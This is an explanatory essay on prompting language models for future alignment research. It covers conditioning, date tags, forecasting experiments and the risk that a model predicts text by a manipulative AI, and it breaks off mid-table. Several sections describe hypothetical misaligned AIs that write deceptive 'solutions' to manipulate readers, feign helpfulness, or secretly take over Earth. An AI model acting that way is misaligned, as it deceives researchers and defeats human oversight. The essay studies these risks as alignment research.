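# Asking language models for research from the future

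## How a language model can be asked for research that does not exist yet

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Engineers train it on a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, adjusting its internal numbers whenever it predicts the next piece poorly. To generate text, the program draws a piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It will continue any opening, including that of a document nobody has written. A user can therefore type the title of a paper, give it a date some years ahead, and have the program generate the rest.

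In 2022 and 2023 a small group of researchers asked whether a language model's attempt at future research could be worth reading. They were mainly interested in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users want. If a model could write the alignment research that people would otherwise produce in ten or thirty years, we could have it now.

### From next-word guesses to assistants

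Engineers call these pieces tokens, and a token is usually a short word or part of a longer one. The first phase of training is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why a task as simple as predicting text produces so much ability. Suppose a text contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the first line of a worked solution. A model can reliably predict the remaining lines only if it can do long multiplication. Or suppose that in a story, Linda asks David for a reference while David secretly wants the same job. To predict the lukewarm letter he writes, a model needs some representation of what David wants.

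A base model makes only a rudimentary assistant, so developers fine-tune it on dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, making helpful and accurate replies more probable. Marks and colleagues think the fine-tuned model still works much as the base model did, by predicting what the Assistant would say next, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The proposals of 2022 and 2023 start from the base model, but nearly everyone today prompts a fine-tuned one.

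Both kinds have a training cutoff, the date when their training text ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2023 for Claude Opus 3. A model has no papers from after its cutoff to imitate, so whatever it writes under a later date is either an extrapolation or a pastiche, and the two can look alike.

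Supplying an opening is a form of conditioning, in the sense that the word has in probability theory. A base model in effect gives every possible text a probability. Once the opening is fixed, the probability of a particular continuation is

P(continuation | opening) = P(opening followed by continuation) / P(opening),

where the vertical bar means "given". Of all the documents that might begin this way, the formula picks out the share that go on in that way. Lucassen (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, puts it less formally: to prompt a model is to have it assume that this text was in its training data, and to see how it expects the text to go on. The opening need not describe anything that ever happened. In Jozdien's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) the example is a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the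 Earth. A good enough model would continue it with the broadcast that people would probably make in that situation, down to its timing, since communications might fail some while before the impact.

### The world behind the text

Nobody fully knows how a language model arrives at its predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several possibilities, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power, and works out the consequences of one, that a language model is a predictive model. On this view, it outputs whatever text or other observation would most likely appear given what it has been shown. To do this well, it must keep track of hidden states, which are features of the world that no document shows directly but that affect what people write. One such feature is the year in which somebody collected the training text.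 The model isn't given the year separately, so it has to estimate it.

Hubinger and colleagues borrow the idea of a camera from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The report describes a predictor that learns from the footage of security cameras guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows it still in place, the footage is the same as if nothing had happened, so the predictor will output the same frames in both cases. For a language model, Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean the whole process that turns the world into training text. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a program scrapes it, a filter throws part of it away, and what remains becomes the tokens that the model learns to predict.

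A prompt can never condition directly on a fact, because it can establish only that its text was observed. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. Including "The following proof is correct" in a prompt doesn't guarantee a correct proof, since people also write that above wrong ones. Typing "New York Times" over an article is a weaker condition than the article appearing at the newspaper's own web address, and someone could fake even the address. A prompt therefore has to condition on a fact indirectly, through observations that would be hard to explain if the fact were false. To condition on a world that has united behind alignment research, Lucassen suggests writing the press statements, news stories and research publications that such a world would leave on its internet, putting them all in the prompt, and ending with a title such as "Overview of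 Alignment Research 2020-2030".

The model's use of these observations resembles an everyday inference. Suppose that in one town it rains on 20 nights out of 100, and a cleaning truck hoses down the street on 5 of the 80 dry nights. A resident who has not yet looked outside should put the chance of overnight rain at 20 percent. This is her prior, the probability of a hypothesis before she takes the evidence into account. Then she sees that the street is wet. The street is wet on 25 mornings out of 100, and rain is the cause on 20 of them, so the chance of rain is now 80 percent. This is her posterior. In a desert town where it rains on one night in 100 and the truck comes on 5 of the others, the chance of rain given the same wet street would be only one in six, because the prior is lower.

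Evidence of this sort also affects predictions about the past. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, if somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. A prompt that contains a finished research result thus changes what the model predicts about the years leading up to it, in ways the prompt's writer cannot choose. They give the example of a prompt in which Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has little information about him may predict that he moved to be near his family, while one that has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area may predict that an earthquake made him leave.

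Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) describes a prompt in which Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and then answers questions well. Alice could be a real expert who wants to help, an overconfident amateur who got lucky, or an AI system that wants to turn everything into paperclips and is pretending to help for now. To make the lucky amateur less likely, Jermyn suggests adding 132 mathematical theorems to the prompt, with Alice's proofs of them. Few amateurs could prove the theorems, but the paperclip system could prove them just as well as the expert, so the proofs don't change the relative probability of those two.

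The hidden states in the paper should be taken less literally than its diagrams suggest. According to a reply to a reader of the online version, Hubinger and colleagues do not expect a real model to contain a network of explicit hypotheses or to reason backward step by step; both are aids to thinking about how a predictor might behave. A commenter under Jermyn's post raised a related doubt. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding, so the commenter asked why a text predictor should need to simulate a world in order to write a paper. This is a good objection to the idea that the model contains simulated scientists at work. It is a weaker objection to the claim the argument needs, which is that the text shifts with the evidence roughly as it would if somebody had reasoned about its likely source. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a capable model must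 do more than imitate one author at a time. What an author writes depends on her surroundings, so the model has to represent those too, though in less detail the further removed they are from the text.

### One title, with and without an institution

Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always chose the most probable token. Their first prompt was only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there is no single solution, then gave general advice about defining a system's goals and adding ethical considerations.

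The essay is quite a good prediction, and it fails only for the person who wanted a solution. If a paper with that title had appeared at the time, it would more likely have discussed what a solution might involve than contained one.

Then they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organization in the field. This time the model wrote an introduction without the earlier evasion, saying that the report presents a full solution, with a set of principles and strategies to follow. In their interpretation, a document that carries the name of a serious research group is more likely to solve the problem, or at least to claim that it does.

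The new title plainly changed what the text claims, but the sample doesn't show whether it changed the quality of the ideas, because the introduction promises principles and names none. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had elicited an article claiming to solve alignment but did not know whether it was the model's best attempt. They report that each sample was their first try, with no selection. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the ARC label, but they removed that example after further tests made them doubt that the date had any real effect. They also tried some of the prompts on the base model, davinci. At temperature zero it mostly repeated itself, but like the other model, it did not seem to treat the bare title as the heading of a genuine solution. These are single runs on models now several generations old, so they illustrate the idea but are not evidence of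 what a current model would write.

### Why the future, and why a predictor

Changing the institution on the title page helps only up to a point. A model that predicts only the present can be conditioned only on things that somebody might plausibly do now. If the prompt asks for more, the most likely continuation is one in which it does not happen. Hubinger and colleagues observe that this holds even if the model has the skill to do the task, because the prompt can't elicit a skill that no plausible author has. Future researchers would be more capable authors, because they would have read papers that do not exist yet and had years to build one result on another. Lucassen emphasizes those uninterrupted years, because some problems do not go faster when more people work on them at once, and a model could predict the results of a decade of thought without taking a decade to do it.

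A developer could get research more directly by training a system to pursue the goal of solving alignment and letting it choose its own actions, but its goals might turn out to be the wrong ones. Prediction is attractive because it seems to need no such agent and so avoids this danger. Jozdien writes that a predictive model ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they serve an aim. If the model is conditioned on there being a great many paperclips, it predicts that a person goes to a store and buys them. Hubinger and colleagues also require the predictor to be myopic, meaning that each output is its best available prediction and is never chosen to make later predictions easier. They think prediction is the easiest objective to train into a model without some other goal taking its place, because it is so simple.

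Hubinger (2025) revisits that last claim in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and judges that it has held up, since much larger models trained only to predict have so far remained predictors. He once put the chance that pre-training alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10 percent, and now puts it at 1 to 5 percent. He is assessing his own forecast, and it covers only pre-training. He worries much more about the later stages, in which developers reward a model for getting things done.

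The wider idea grew out of a series of online posts. A pseudonymous writer, janus, had described language models as simulators, which can generate many characters without sharing the goals of any of them. Jozdien credits janus with the strategy of using such a model for alignment research. Hubinger posted a short challenge to find conditions that would reveal whether a simulated helper named Alice was deceptive, and Jermyn's post was a reply to it. Jozdien and Johannes Treutlein followed with posts in July 2022. Treutlein asked what exactly a text predictor should compute for people to use it safely in alignment research. In September, Lucassen posted about which scenarios to request and when the risk outweighs the benefit. Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton then wrote the January 2023 paper together.

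All of them saw that a predictor with no goals of its own can still write exactly what a system with very bad goals would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, and nobody should follow that person's advice, however ordinary the person is. Anyone who prompts a model for future research therefore needs to know whether the model is predicting a document from the future or one from a counterfactual present, an imagined version of today in which somebody has already written it. They also need to know whether the model is imitating the human researchers they had in mind or an AI system, which may be the more likely author of a text so far ahead of its time.

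## Text stamped with dates, and whether a future date reaches the future

Suppose somebody starts a prompt with "Alignment Forum, 14 March 2050" and has a language model write the rest. The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post work on AI alignment. A model trained on its archive might extrapolate the trend in its posts to 2050, or it might write what somebody today would write under a made-up date.

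Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their day mostly predicted a counterfactual present rather than the future, even when the requested document was very unlikely to exist already. This hardly matters for an ordinary request. But if such a model is asked for a full solution to alignment, it must predict either a present in which the solution already exists for some strange reason, or a document that is not actually a solution.

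### Novels, jokes and prompts

The training text contains many documents dated after the cutoff. Science fiction writers, forecasters and practical jokers wrote them all before the cutoff, so the model has no example of a genuine future date.

Misjudging whether a document really comes from the future adds little to a model's training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose the model gives even odds to a document being from the future or invented in the present, and it was invented. The model's loss is then at most −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit more than if it had been certain. That is very little over a whole document, so training may leave the model uncertain. But every correction pushes the model towards treating such documents as invented, since no training document comes from after the cutoff.

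Hubinger and colleagues also see reasons why a model might still predict text from the future. The training text covers many different years, so text from one more year would not be unusual, and the model can't infer with certainty when the collection stopped. Developers also sometimes fine-tune a model trained on text up to 2021 on text from 2022. If the model's "camera", its learned representation of how its data was collected, includes that later stage, it should predict documents from after the first cutoff. But if the model has learned a camera with a strict end date, a later date in the prompt may not refer to anything the camera could record.

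The obvious present-day explanation for a text with a future date is that it is fiction. Their example is a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", a title that would suit a serious book or an April Fools' joke equally well. They suggest adding observations that a joke would not produce. The prompt could show the post on several different days, none of them April 1, along with technical analyses from other sites, reports in reliable newspapers and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. The signatures would be the best evidence, but the prompt's writer would need the researchers' keys to produce them.

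Adding more evidence can also make a prompt less convincing. A bundle of astonishing news reports from 2050 looks a lot like a prompt that somebody wrote to get predictions from a language model, and the training text now contains many such prompts. A model that treats the bundle as one of them may simply write more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues considered screening prompts with a second model trained to tell real observations from invented ones, but they doubt that this can work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. RSA-2048, for instance, is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A real page from the future might include the factors, which one multiplication would confirm, but nobody can put them in a prompt today. The prompt's writer can leave such details out, but only if they can spot them all.

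The alternative is a model that recognizes a prompt as a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the prompt's contents were real. Hubinger and colleagues expected developers to work on this for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its prompts is of little use.

### A tag that the document's author can't choose

Their main remedy for the problem of fiction is metadata conditioning. The developers tag every training document with its true date and web address. A user can then prompt the model with the tag of the document they want, such as alignmentforum.org and a day in 2050. If a novel written in 2019 has a chapter headed 2050, its tag still gives the date as 2019. From many such cases, the model can learn to judge when a document was written by its tag rather than by dates in the text.

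Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested the details. A special marker opens the tag, the address and date follow in random order, and another marker closes it. The tag goes at a random point in the document so that the model learns to predict both text from a date and a date from text. If the tag were always at the top, the model would learn only the first. A user can then interrupt the model in the middle of a post that has 2050 only in its heading, insert the opening marker and read the probability of each possible date. If most of the probability falls on 2023, the model has been writing a present-day document.

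A commenter in an online forum proposed a version for science. Developers would tag every scientific paper as one, with its publication date and citation count, and the user would ask for a highly cited paper from 2040. The commenter argued that nearly everything that now mentions a publication in 2040 is science fiction, and that accurate tags would let the model distinguish it from research. The model would then only have to predict that a journal like *Nature* will not have become a crank journal by then.

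The citation count is a more awkward condition than the date. It selects for influence, and researchers cite reviews, software and some famous mistakes more than most correct results. Papers also collect citations over years, so a count of 5,000 on a paper from 2040 implies that somebody recorded the count well after 2040, and the model has to extrapolate even further.

Metadata conditioning works only if the tags are more trustworthy than the text. Let *g* be the probability, in the model's prediction, that a document is a genuine one from 2050, and *m* the probability that it is a present-day document with a wrong tag saying 2050. Then

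P(from 2050 | tag says 2050) = g / (g + m).

As an invented example, let *g* be one in ten million and *m* one in a million. A wrong tag is then ten times as likely as a real post from 2050, so the posterior probability that a post with that tag comes from the future is only 1 in 11. If careful labelling lowers *m* to one in a hundred million, that probability rises to 10 in 11. Since *g* is bound to be tiny, even rare labelling errors can spoil the method.

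Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit in advance to never deliberately mislabelling training data, and to make this commitment as evident to the model as they can. Prompts are exempt, because the method depends on giving them false dates. They think this is consistent as long as the model has learned to predict only text collected as training data. If it has instead learned to predict any text that resembles its training data, then prompts with false dates are part of what it predicts, which again makes the date tags less reliable. Developers who keep the commitment can also still mislabel data by accident, and anyone who dates old web pages by machine will make some mistakes.

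### Training in time order

Another option is to train on text in chronological order. The model would then always be predicting text newer than what it had already seen, so a request about next month would look like every task it had before.

The longer the jump into the future, the fewer training examples dated text provides. Suppose the text runs from 2000 to 2025. Daily batches provide about 9,000 one-day steps, while yearly batches provide 25 one-year steps. For ten-year jumps, the developers could train the model on text up to 2000, jump to 2010 and then jump to 2020, which makes two examples. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't think it fatal, because a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead can be run repeatedly to reach further. However, each run would build on the model's earlier output, so errors can accumulate. Elsewhere, they also warn that a model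 may recognize its own output in the prompt, in which case almost anything it writes is a valid prediction of what it would write.

Developers could also keep the requested document set in the present and remove from the training text whatever makes it implausible, provided that the model does not simply learn to predict their filter. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model might do some of this by itself. Given an unusually good alignment paper from today, it could predict a world in which the whole field is further along, because that is more plausible than a single isolated breakthrough.

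### What models made of a future date

Hubinger and colleagues ran informal tests of their own and report no counts. Even when explicitly told to write from a later date, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present. They also gave text-davinci-002, a slightly older version of GPT-3.5, newspaper excerpts under various dates and asked it to judge whether each was authentic. It often accepted an excerpt dated before 2022 and rejected the same excerpt with a later date, even if nothing in the article pointed to a particular year.

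The effect did not grow steadily as the dates moved further into the future. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed plain clues, accepting a report on the Democrats' success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and one on snowy weather in New York in July. Because of these tests, the researchers dropped the future date from their draft, and they conclude only that they "weakly believe" the model treats text about the future as fiction.

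The test may not support even that. In 2022, anyone shown a newspaper article dated 2050 should call it a fake, so the model is right to reject it. It doesn't follow that the model would write a fake if prompted with the same date.

Later models also do not reliably identify the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), one of several studies of this problem, gives the example of Google's Nano Banana, whose answer to a question about events in December 2024 placed that date in the future, although the model's documented cutoff is June 2025. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about any month for years afterward, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff.

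In *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated how similar events are to the present. Their ratings peaked sharply at "now" and fell faster towards the future than towards the past. Beyond fifty years, the ratings of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini fluctuated widely. The verdicts of text-davinci-002 fluctuated similarly between 2050 and 2100.

### Training with dates and addresses

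The closest thing to a proper trial of date tags predates the proposal. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) took T5, a language model made by Google, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They hid a name or a date in each sentence and had the model fill it in. They trained one version on sentences without dates and another with the year in front of every sentence, as in "year: 2014". The third version was a set of nine models, one for each year. They tested all three on news from 2019 and 2020.

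F1 in the table measures how much the words the model fills in overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Version | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| One model per year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
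| Year in front | 32.1 | 29.5 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

Putting the year in front helped a little on text from the years after training, as the proposal would predict. (T5 had originally trained on web text from April 2019, so the first months of this "future" were not wholly new to it.) Dhingra and colleagues also tested the models on facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. The dated version did better again, with an F1 of 22.2 against 19.8 for the version without dates. But they found that none of the models had predicted any fact that changed after training, and that the date had only helped the model retain facts that stayed the same.

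Dates did make the model's confidence better reflect which facts were uncertain. As the year in the prompt moved from 2019 towards 2029, the dated model's confidence fell fastest on facts that had already changed at least once. On 86 hand-written questions about later years, it was less confident about the location of the NBA All-Star Game than about the location of the Space Needle. Its uncertainty about things that never move stayed flat until 2022 and then began to rise, so a 2050 date would be far outside the range where its uncertainty was reasonable.

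They also found a drawback to training in strict time order. Models that they trained further on 2019 text alone lost information about earlier years. Mixing old text back in prevented most of the loss, at least for the model with dates, but the training text then no longer runs strictly from past to future.

More recent work mostly uses tags to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training and leaves it out for the last 10 percent, so that the finished model also works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion. Tags for topic or quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained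 tags sped up training. The address half of the proposed tag is therefore practical and makes training more efficient, but this is no evidence that a tag dated 2050 would make a model produce text like what will actually be written in 2050.

Tags can also do some harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that tags improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. The paper's explanation is that a model that always has the tag gets less practice at inferring the kind of text from a few words. Placing tags at random points might reduce this problem, since the model would often have to read some text before reaching the tag.

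*TiMoE* (2025) builds time into the model itself by combining several small models, each trained on text from a different period, and using the date of a question to switch off the ones from later periods. On questions whose answers depend on the date, its best versions beat ordinary models of similar size by about 3 percent. The design helps keep later knowledge out of an answer about 2015, but it has no additional model to switch on for a date beyond the last period.

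### Stories from after the cutoff

If models treat text with a future date as fiction, perhaps a request for fiction can produce a forecast. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested this in mid-2023 with ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, whose training text ended in September 2021. They asked about the March 2022 Academy Awards, either directly or by asking for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times.

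The stories did far better than the direct questions. ChatGPT-4 picked Will Smith as best actor in 19 trials with the direct question and in 97 with the story. Correct answers rose from 25 to 100 for best supporting actor and from 13 to 42 for best actress. It failed on best picture, with 18 correct answers even with the story. As a check, they asked for things nobody could have predicted, such as winning lottery numbers, and every prompt failed.

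Much of the gain came from getting a single answer. In the direct trials for best actor, ChatGPT-4 named one actor only 26 times and otherwise declined or listed several. Smith accounts for 19 of those 26, or 73 percent, which is much closer to the story's 97 percent. The story does seem to have changed the guess for best actress, because Jessica Chastain received only 13 of the 59 single answers to the direct question, or 22 percent. Near-unanimity is also weak evidence that a guess is right. In the same scene for best supporting actor, ChatGPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons the winner 83 times, and he lost.

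Pham and Cunningham then asked for monthly inflation rates. Both models refused every direct request. In a story where an unnamed economist lectures to students, the figures were mostly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, ChatGPT-4's figures were closer, though they matched consumers' expectations better than actual inflation. Even for October 2021, only a month after the training text ended, 90 percent of its figures ranged from 2.5 to 6.25 percent.

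Naming a better-informed speaker thus helped, as the ARC label seemed to. But when the prompt also mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on its oil and gas, ChatGPT-4's inflation figures were lower and less accurate. A predictor that conditions well should become more accurate when given true and relevant news, so this is a bad sign for prompts that rely on many future headlines.

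A larger test did not reproduce the advantage of stories. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the models' cutoffs, along with summaries of the news up to each question's opening. Lu used one prompt to ask for a probability and another to ask for a script, set on the day of the outcome, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened.

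Lu graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On the main set of 334 questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 when asked directly and 0.199 with the script. Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script, and the exception, a Qwen model, improved only from 0.192 to 0.187.

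Lu had to specify in the script prompt that the two experts never get things wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes had them sighing over a mistaken prediction. Such a scene is natural in a story, and it shows how the format can lead a model to write what suits a story. The newer models also no longer refused to forecast, apart from two Chinese ones that skipped nine questions on Taiwan, so stories had lost the main advantage they had in 2023.

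### Setting the date back

Testing a prompt with a future date means waiting for that date or using a model that is already out of date. A quicker test is to tell a current model that it is some earlier year and see whether its answers change as they should. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, using 1,667 questions of three kinds. Some asked for a fact, such as who is president of the United States. Others asked for the meaning of a word, such as "TikTok" as of about 2010. The rest asked about something that a later event had changed. For instance, a model told that it is 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 has not happened yet.

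The models adjusted about 82.5 percent of the plain facts and 70 percent of the meanings, where the instruction applied directly. They adjusted only 19.2 percent of the answers that depended on a later event, where applying the instruction took one more causal step. Models trained to reason before answering did better on the questions about later events, with 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 48 percent for o3 under one of the two instructions.

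Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved results with a simple procedure in which the model first stated its assumed cutoff in one sentence, then recalled relevant facts with their years, and only then answered. This raised GPT-4o's score on the causal questions from 57 to 74 percent. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the score to 29 percent, perhaps because the reasoning brought in later events. The absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of questions, since GPT-4o with the same basic instruction had scored only 14 percent in Gao and colleagues' tests.

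In another test, Asai and colleagues took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They set the model's cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The basic instruction succeeded 72 percent of the time and the two-step recall 89.5 percent. Because the right answer was always no, a prompt that only made the model more likely to say no would also have scored well.

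A future date should shape the text just as a past date does. If the prompt says 2050, the methods, the open problems and the papers a researcher would cite should all differ from today's, as well as the heading. A model that needs coaching to answer the 2018 Olympics question correctly is unlikely to make all of these fit the date without help.

### Forecasting an event and writing a result

These experiments test predictions of events and facts that somebody can look up, whereas the proposal is to obtain new research. The Oscars prompt listed the nominees, so a random guess in the acting categories had a one in five chance of being right. Nobody can list the candidate solutions to the alignment problem, and making such a list would be most of the work. The study by Dhingra and colleagues gave the models no list of candidates for the changed facts, and they got none right. The experiments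 also cover much shorter periods. Lu's questions resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast, and the ChatGPT stories reached about a year past the training text, while the proposals involve decades.

In one respect, research from the future is easier to produce than a forecast. A forecast is good only if it matches what happens, but a paper dated 2050 can be useful even if nobody ever writes it, as long as its argument is sound. A model could be wrong about every election until 2050 and still write a valid proof, which a mathematician could check today. The future date would help if it led the model to imitate a better researcher than it otherwise would.

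Forecasting scores don't measure whether a future date makes a model produce better research. A fair test would give one model the same research question under a present date and a future date, then have experts judge the results without knowing which date produced which. It would need many questions, because a future date may also make a paper sound more advanced, with new jargon and citations to work that doesn't exist, and a reader could mistake this for progress. Researchers could also compare papers from models trained only on old text with the papers people later wrote.

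Until someone runs such a test, a date is best treated as a weak condition on an untagged model and a promising but unproven one on a tagged model. Hubinger and colleagues are undecided whether developers should want dates to work, because a model that really predicted the Alignment Forum of 2050 would also have to predict whatever AI systems are posting there by then.

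## A full alignment solution dated one year ahead, and why the model may credit it to an AI

The main objection to asking a model for future research is that the model may predict a text written by an AI system when the user wanted one written by people. Hubinger and colleagues argue this using a prompt dated only one year ahead, in which somebody has published a full solution to the alignment problem.

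The prompt establishes that the solution has appeared but doesn't specify how. Human researchers might have found it, though they would have needed to do in twelve months what they had not managed in all the years before. A predictive model has to take the text as given, however unlikely it is, and predict what follows from the most likely way for it to have appeared. A human breakthrough is improbable, but so is every other explanation for the text, so the prediction depends on how probable each explanation is relative to the others.

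One possible explanation for a full alignment solution appearing within a year is that somebody has built a misaligned AI, far more capable than any human researcher, and that this AI wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this seems far-fetched, but if it is less far-fetched than a human breakthrough, the most probable continuation of the prompt is whatever such an AI would write. This is the dangerous form of the AI-author explanation, the hypothesis within the model's prediction that an AI system rather than a human wrote the requested text.

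Some misaligned AIs would not care about fooling the people behind the prompt, but the argument requires only that others would and that the model can predict this. Lucassen's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a possible motive. An AI may suspect that its whole world is a model's prediction, in which case it could affect the outside world only through the text that people there will read. In Lucassen's cartoon version, the AI has secretly taken over the Earth and spends a thousand years getting humans to do fake alignment research, because somebody outside may copy the resulting code. The AI has whole galaxies at its disposal, so it loses little by spending the time this way.

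### A superb chess game in 1990 and in 2022

Hubinger and colleagues compare the requested solution to an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game most likely came from two exceptional human players. In 2022, the same moves would almost certainly have come from a computer, because computers could play at that level more easily than any human. As AI systems improve, work of the same quality becomes more likely to have an AI author.

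Mathematics seems to be going the same way. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) describes how language models progressed from middle-school problems to winning mathematical olympiads, and then to tackling long-standing open problems. A brilliant proof dated 2027 is therefore much weaker evidence of a human mathematician than one dated 2021. Alignment research has nothing like a chess rating, so it is harder to judge how far AI has progressed in that field.

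A small experiment by Hubinger and colleagues suggests that even an old model made inferences about authorship. They had text-davinci-002 write an article titled "The future of AI" at temperature zero, and it produced a bland essay about business benefits, job losses and nefarious uses. When they added "This article was written by" after the essay, the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the title, with no essay, the model completed it with "Sophia".

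In their interpretation, the model had put most of its probability on an AI author by the end of the essay. They caution that OpenAI had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. They add that the position of the sentence may also matter, since a credit at the end of an article might occur mainly with AI authors. They could reproduce the result on the same day, but the model later gave different outputs for the same prompts, so OpenAI had presumably changed something.

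The essay also wasn't good. If the model inferred an AI author, it did so from the familiar subject and dull style, whereas the chess argument is about work too good for a human to have produced. The sample supports the idea that a model's prediction can include a guess about whether the author is an AI, but it doesn't show that asking for excellent research will change that guess.

### How an improbable text shifts the odds

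Lucassen turned the comparison between explanations into a formula. Lucassen calls a world natural if it contains no manipulative AI. Let *n* be the probability that the predicted world is natural, before the model takes the requested text into account, and let *c* be the probability that the text would appear in a natural world. Lucassen also assumes that a manipulative AI would make sure the text appears, so the probability of the text in a world with such an AI is 1.

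Take *n* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.01, and imagine 10,000 worlds that fit the rest of the model's evidence. In 9,900 of them there is no manipulative AI, and the text appears in one out of every hundred, or 99. In the remaining 100 there is such an AI, and the text appears in all of them. That makes 199 worlds with the text, and in 99 of these, just under half, it has a natural origin. In general,

P(natural origin | text) = *nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*).

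The table gives the result for some invented values.

| | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| *n* = 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| *n* = 0.9 | 47% | 8% | 1% |

A user who is 99 percent sure that no manipulative AI exists can still receive the work of one 91 percent of the time by asking for something that people would produce in only one in a thousand worlds without such an AI. Asking for something people are ten times less likely to produce raises this risk about as much as if a manipulative AI were ten times more likely to exist in the first place.

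The value of *c* depends on what the prompt contains. Anyone can type "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" above an essay, so the bare title has a high *c* and gives the AI explanation almost no advantage. It also produces evasive essays like the one GPT-3.5 wrote under it. To get something better, the user adds observations that a crank's paper would not have, such as endorsements from named experts or years of successful checks. Each of these makes a worthless human paper less likely, but it also lowers *c*, because very few human papers would have such support.

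A solution with a natural origin can also be wrong, because a prompt conditions only on what people would observe. In some of the formula's natural worlds, sincere researchers are wrong. Their paper may not be manipulative, but a reader who trusts it could still build something dangerous.

If a model isn't capable of writing a full solution, asking for one doesn't improve the research and, by the formula, raises the probability of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest writing a series of prompts that describe less and less likely achievements, measuring how much the output improves with each one, and stopping when it no longer improves. For most models, that would mean stopping well before the full solution.

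### When the AI author is harmless

Lucassen's formula includes only manipulative AI. But an aligned AI might also have written the solution, and the user would then get what they wanted from an unexpected author. Lucassen leaves open whether friendly AI systems would matter enough to be worth considering.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the model gives a 90 percent chance that no AI system will be able to write a full solution a year from now, and a 10 percent chance that one will. Human researchers publish the text with probability 0.001 if there is no such system, and the text appears with probability 0.5 if there is one. The probability that humans write the text is then 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the probability that an AI system writes it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Given that the text appears, the chance that an AI wrote it is 0.05/0.0509, or about 98 percent.

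This says nothing yet about the danger, which depends on how the 10 percent divides between aligned and misaligned systems.

| Prior: aligned / misaligned | Human wrote it | Aligned AI wrote it | Misaligned AI wrote it |
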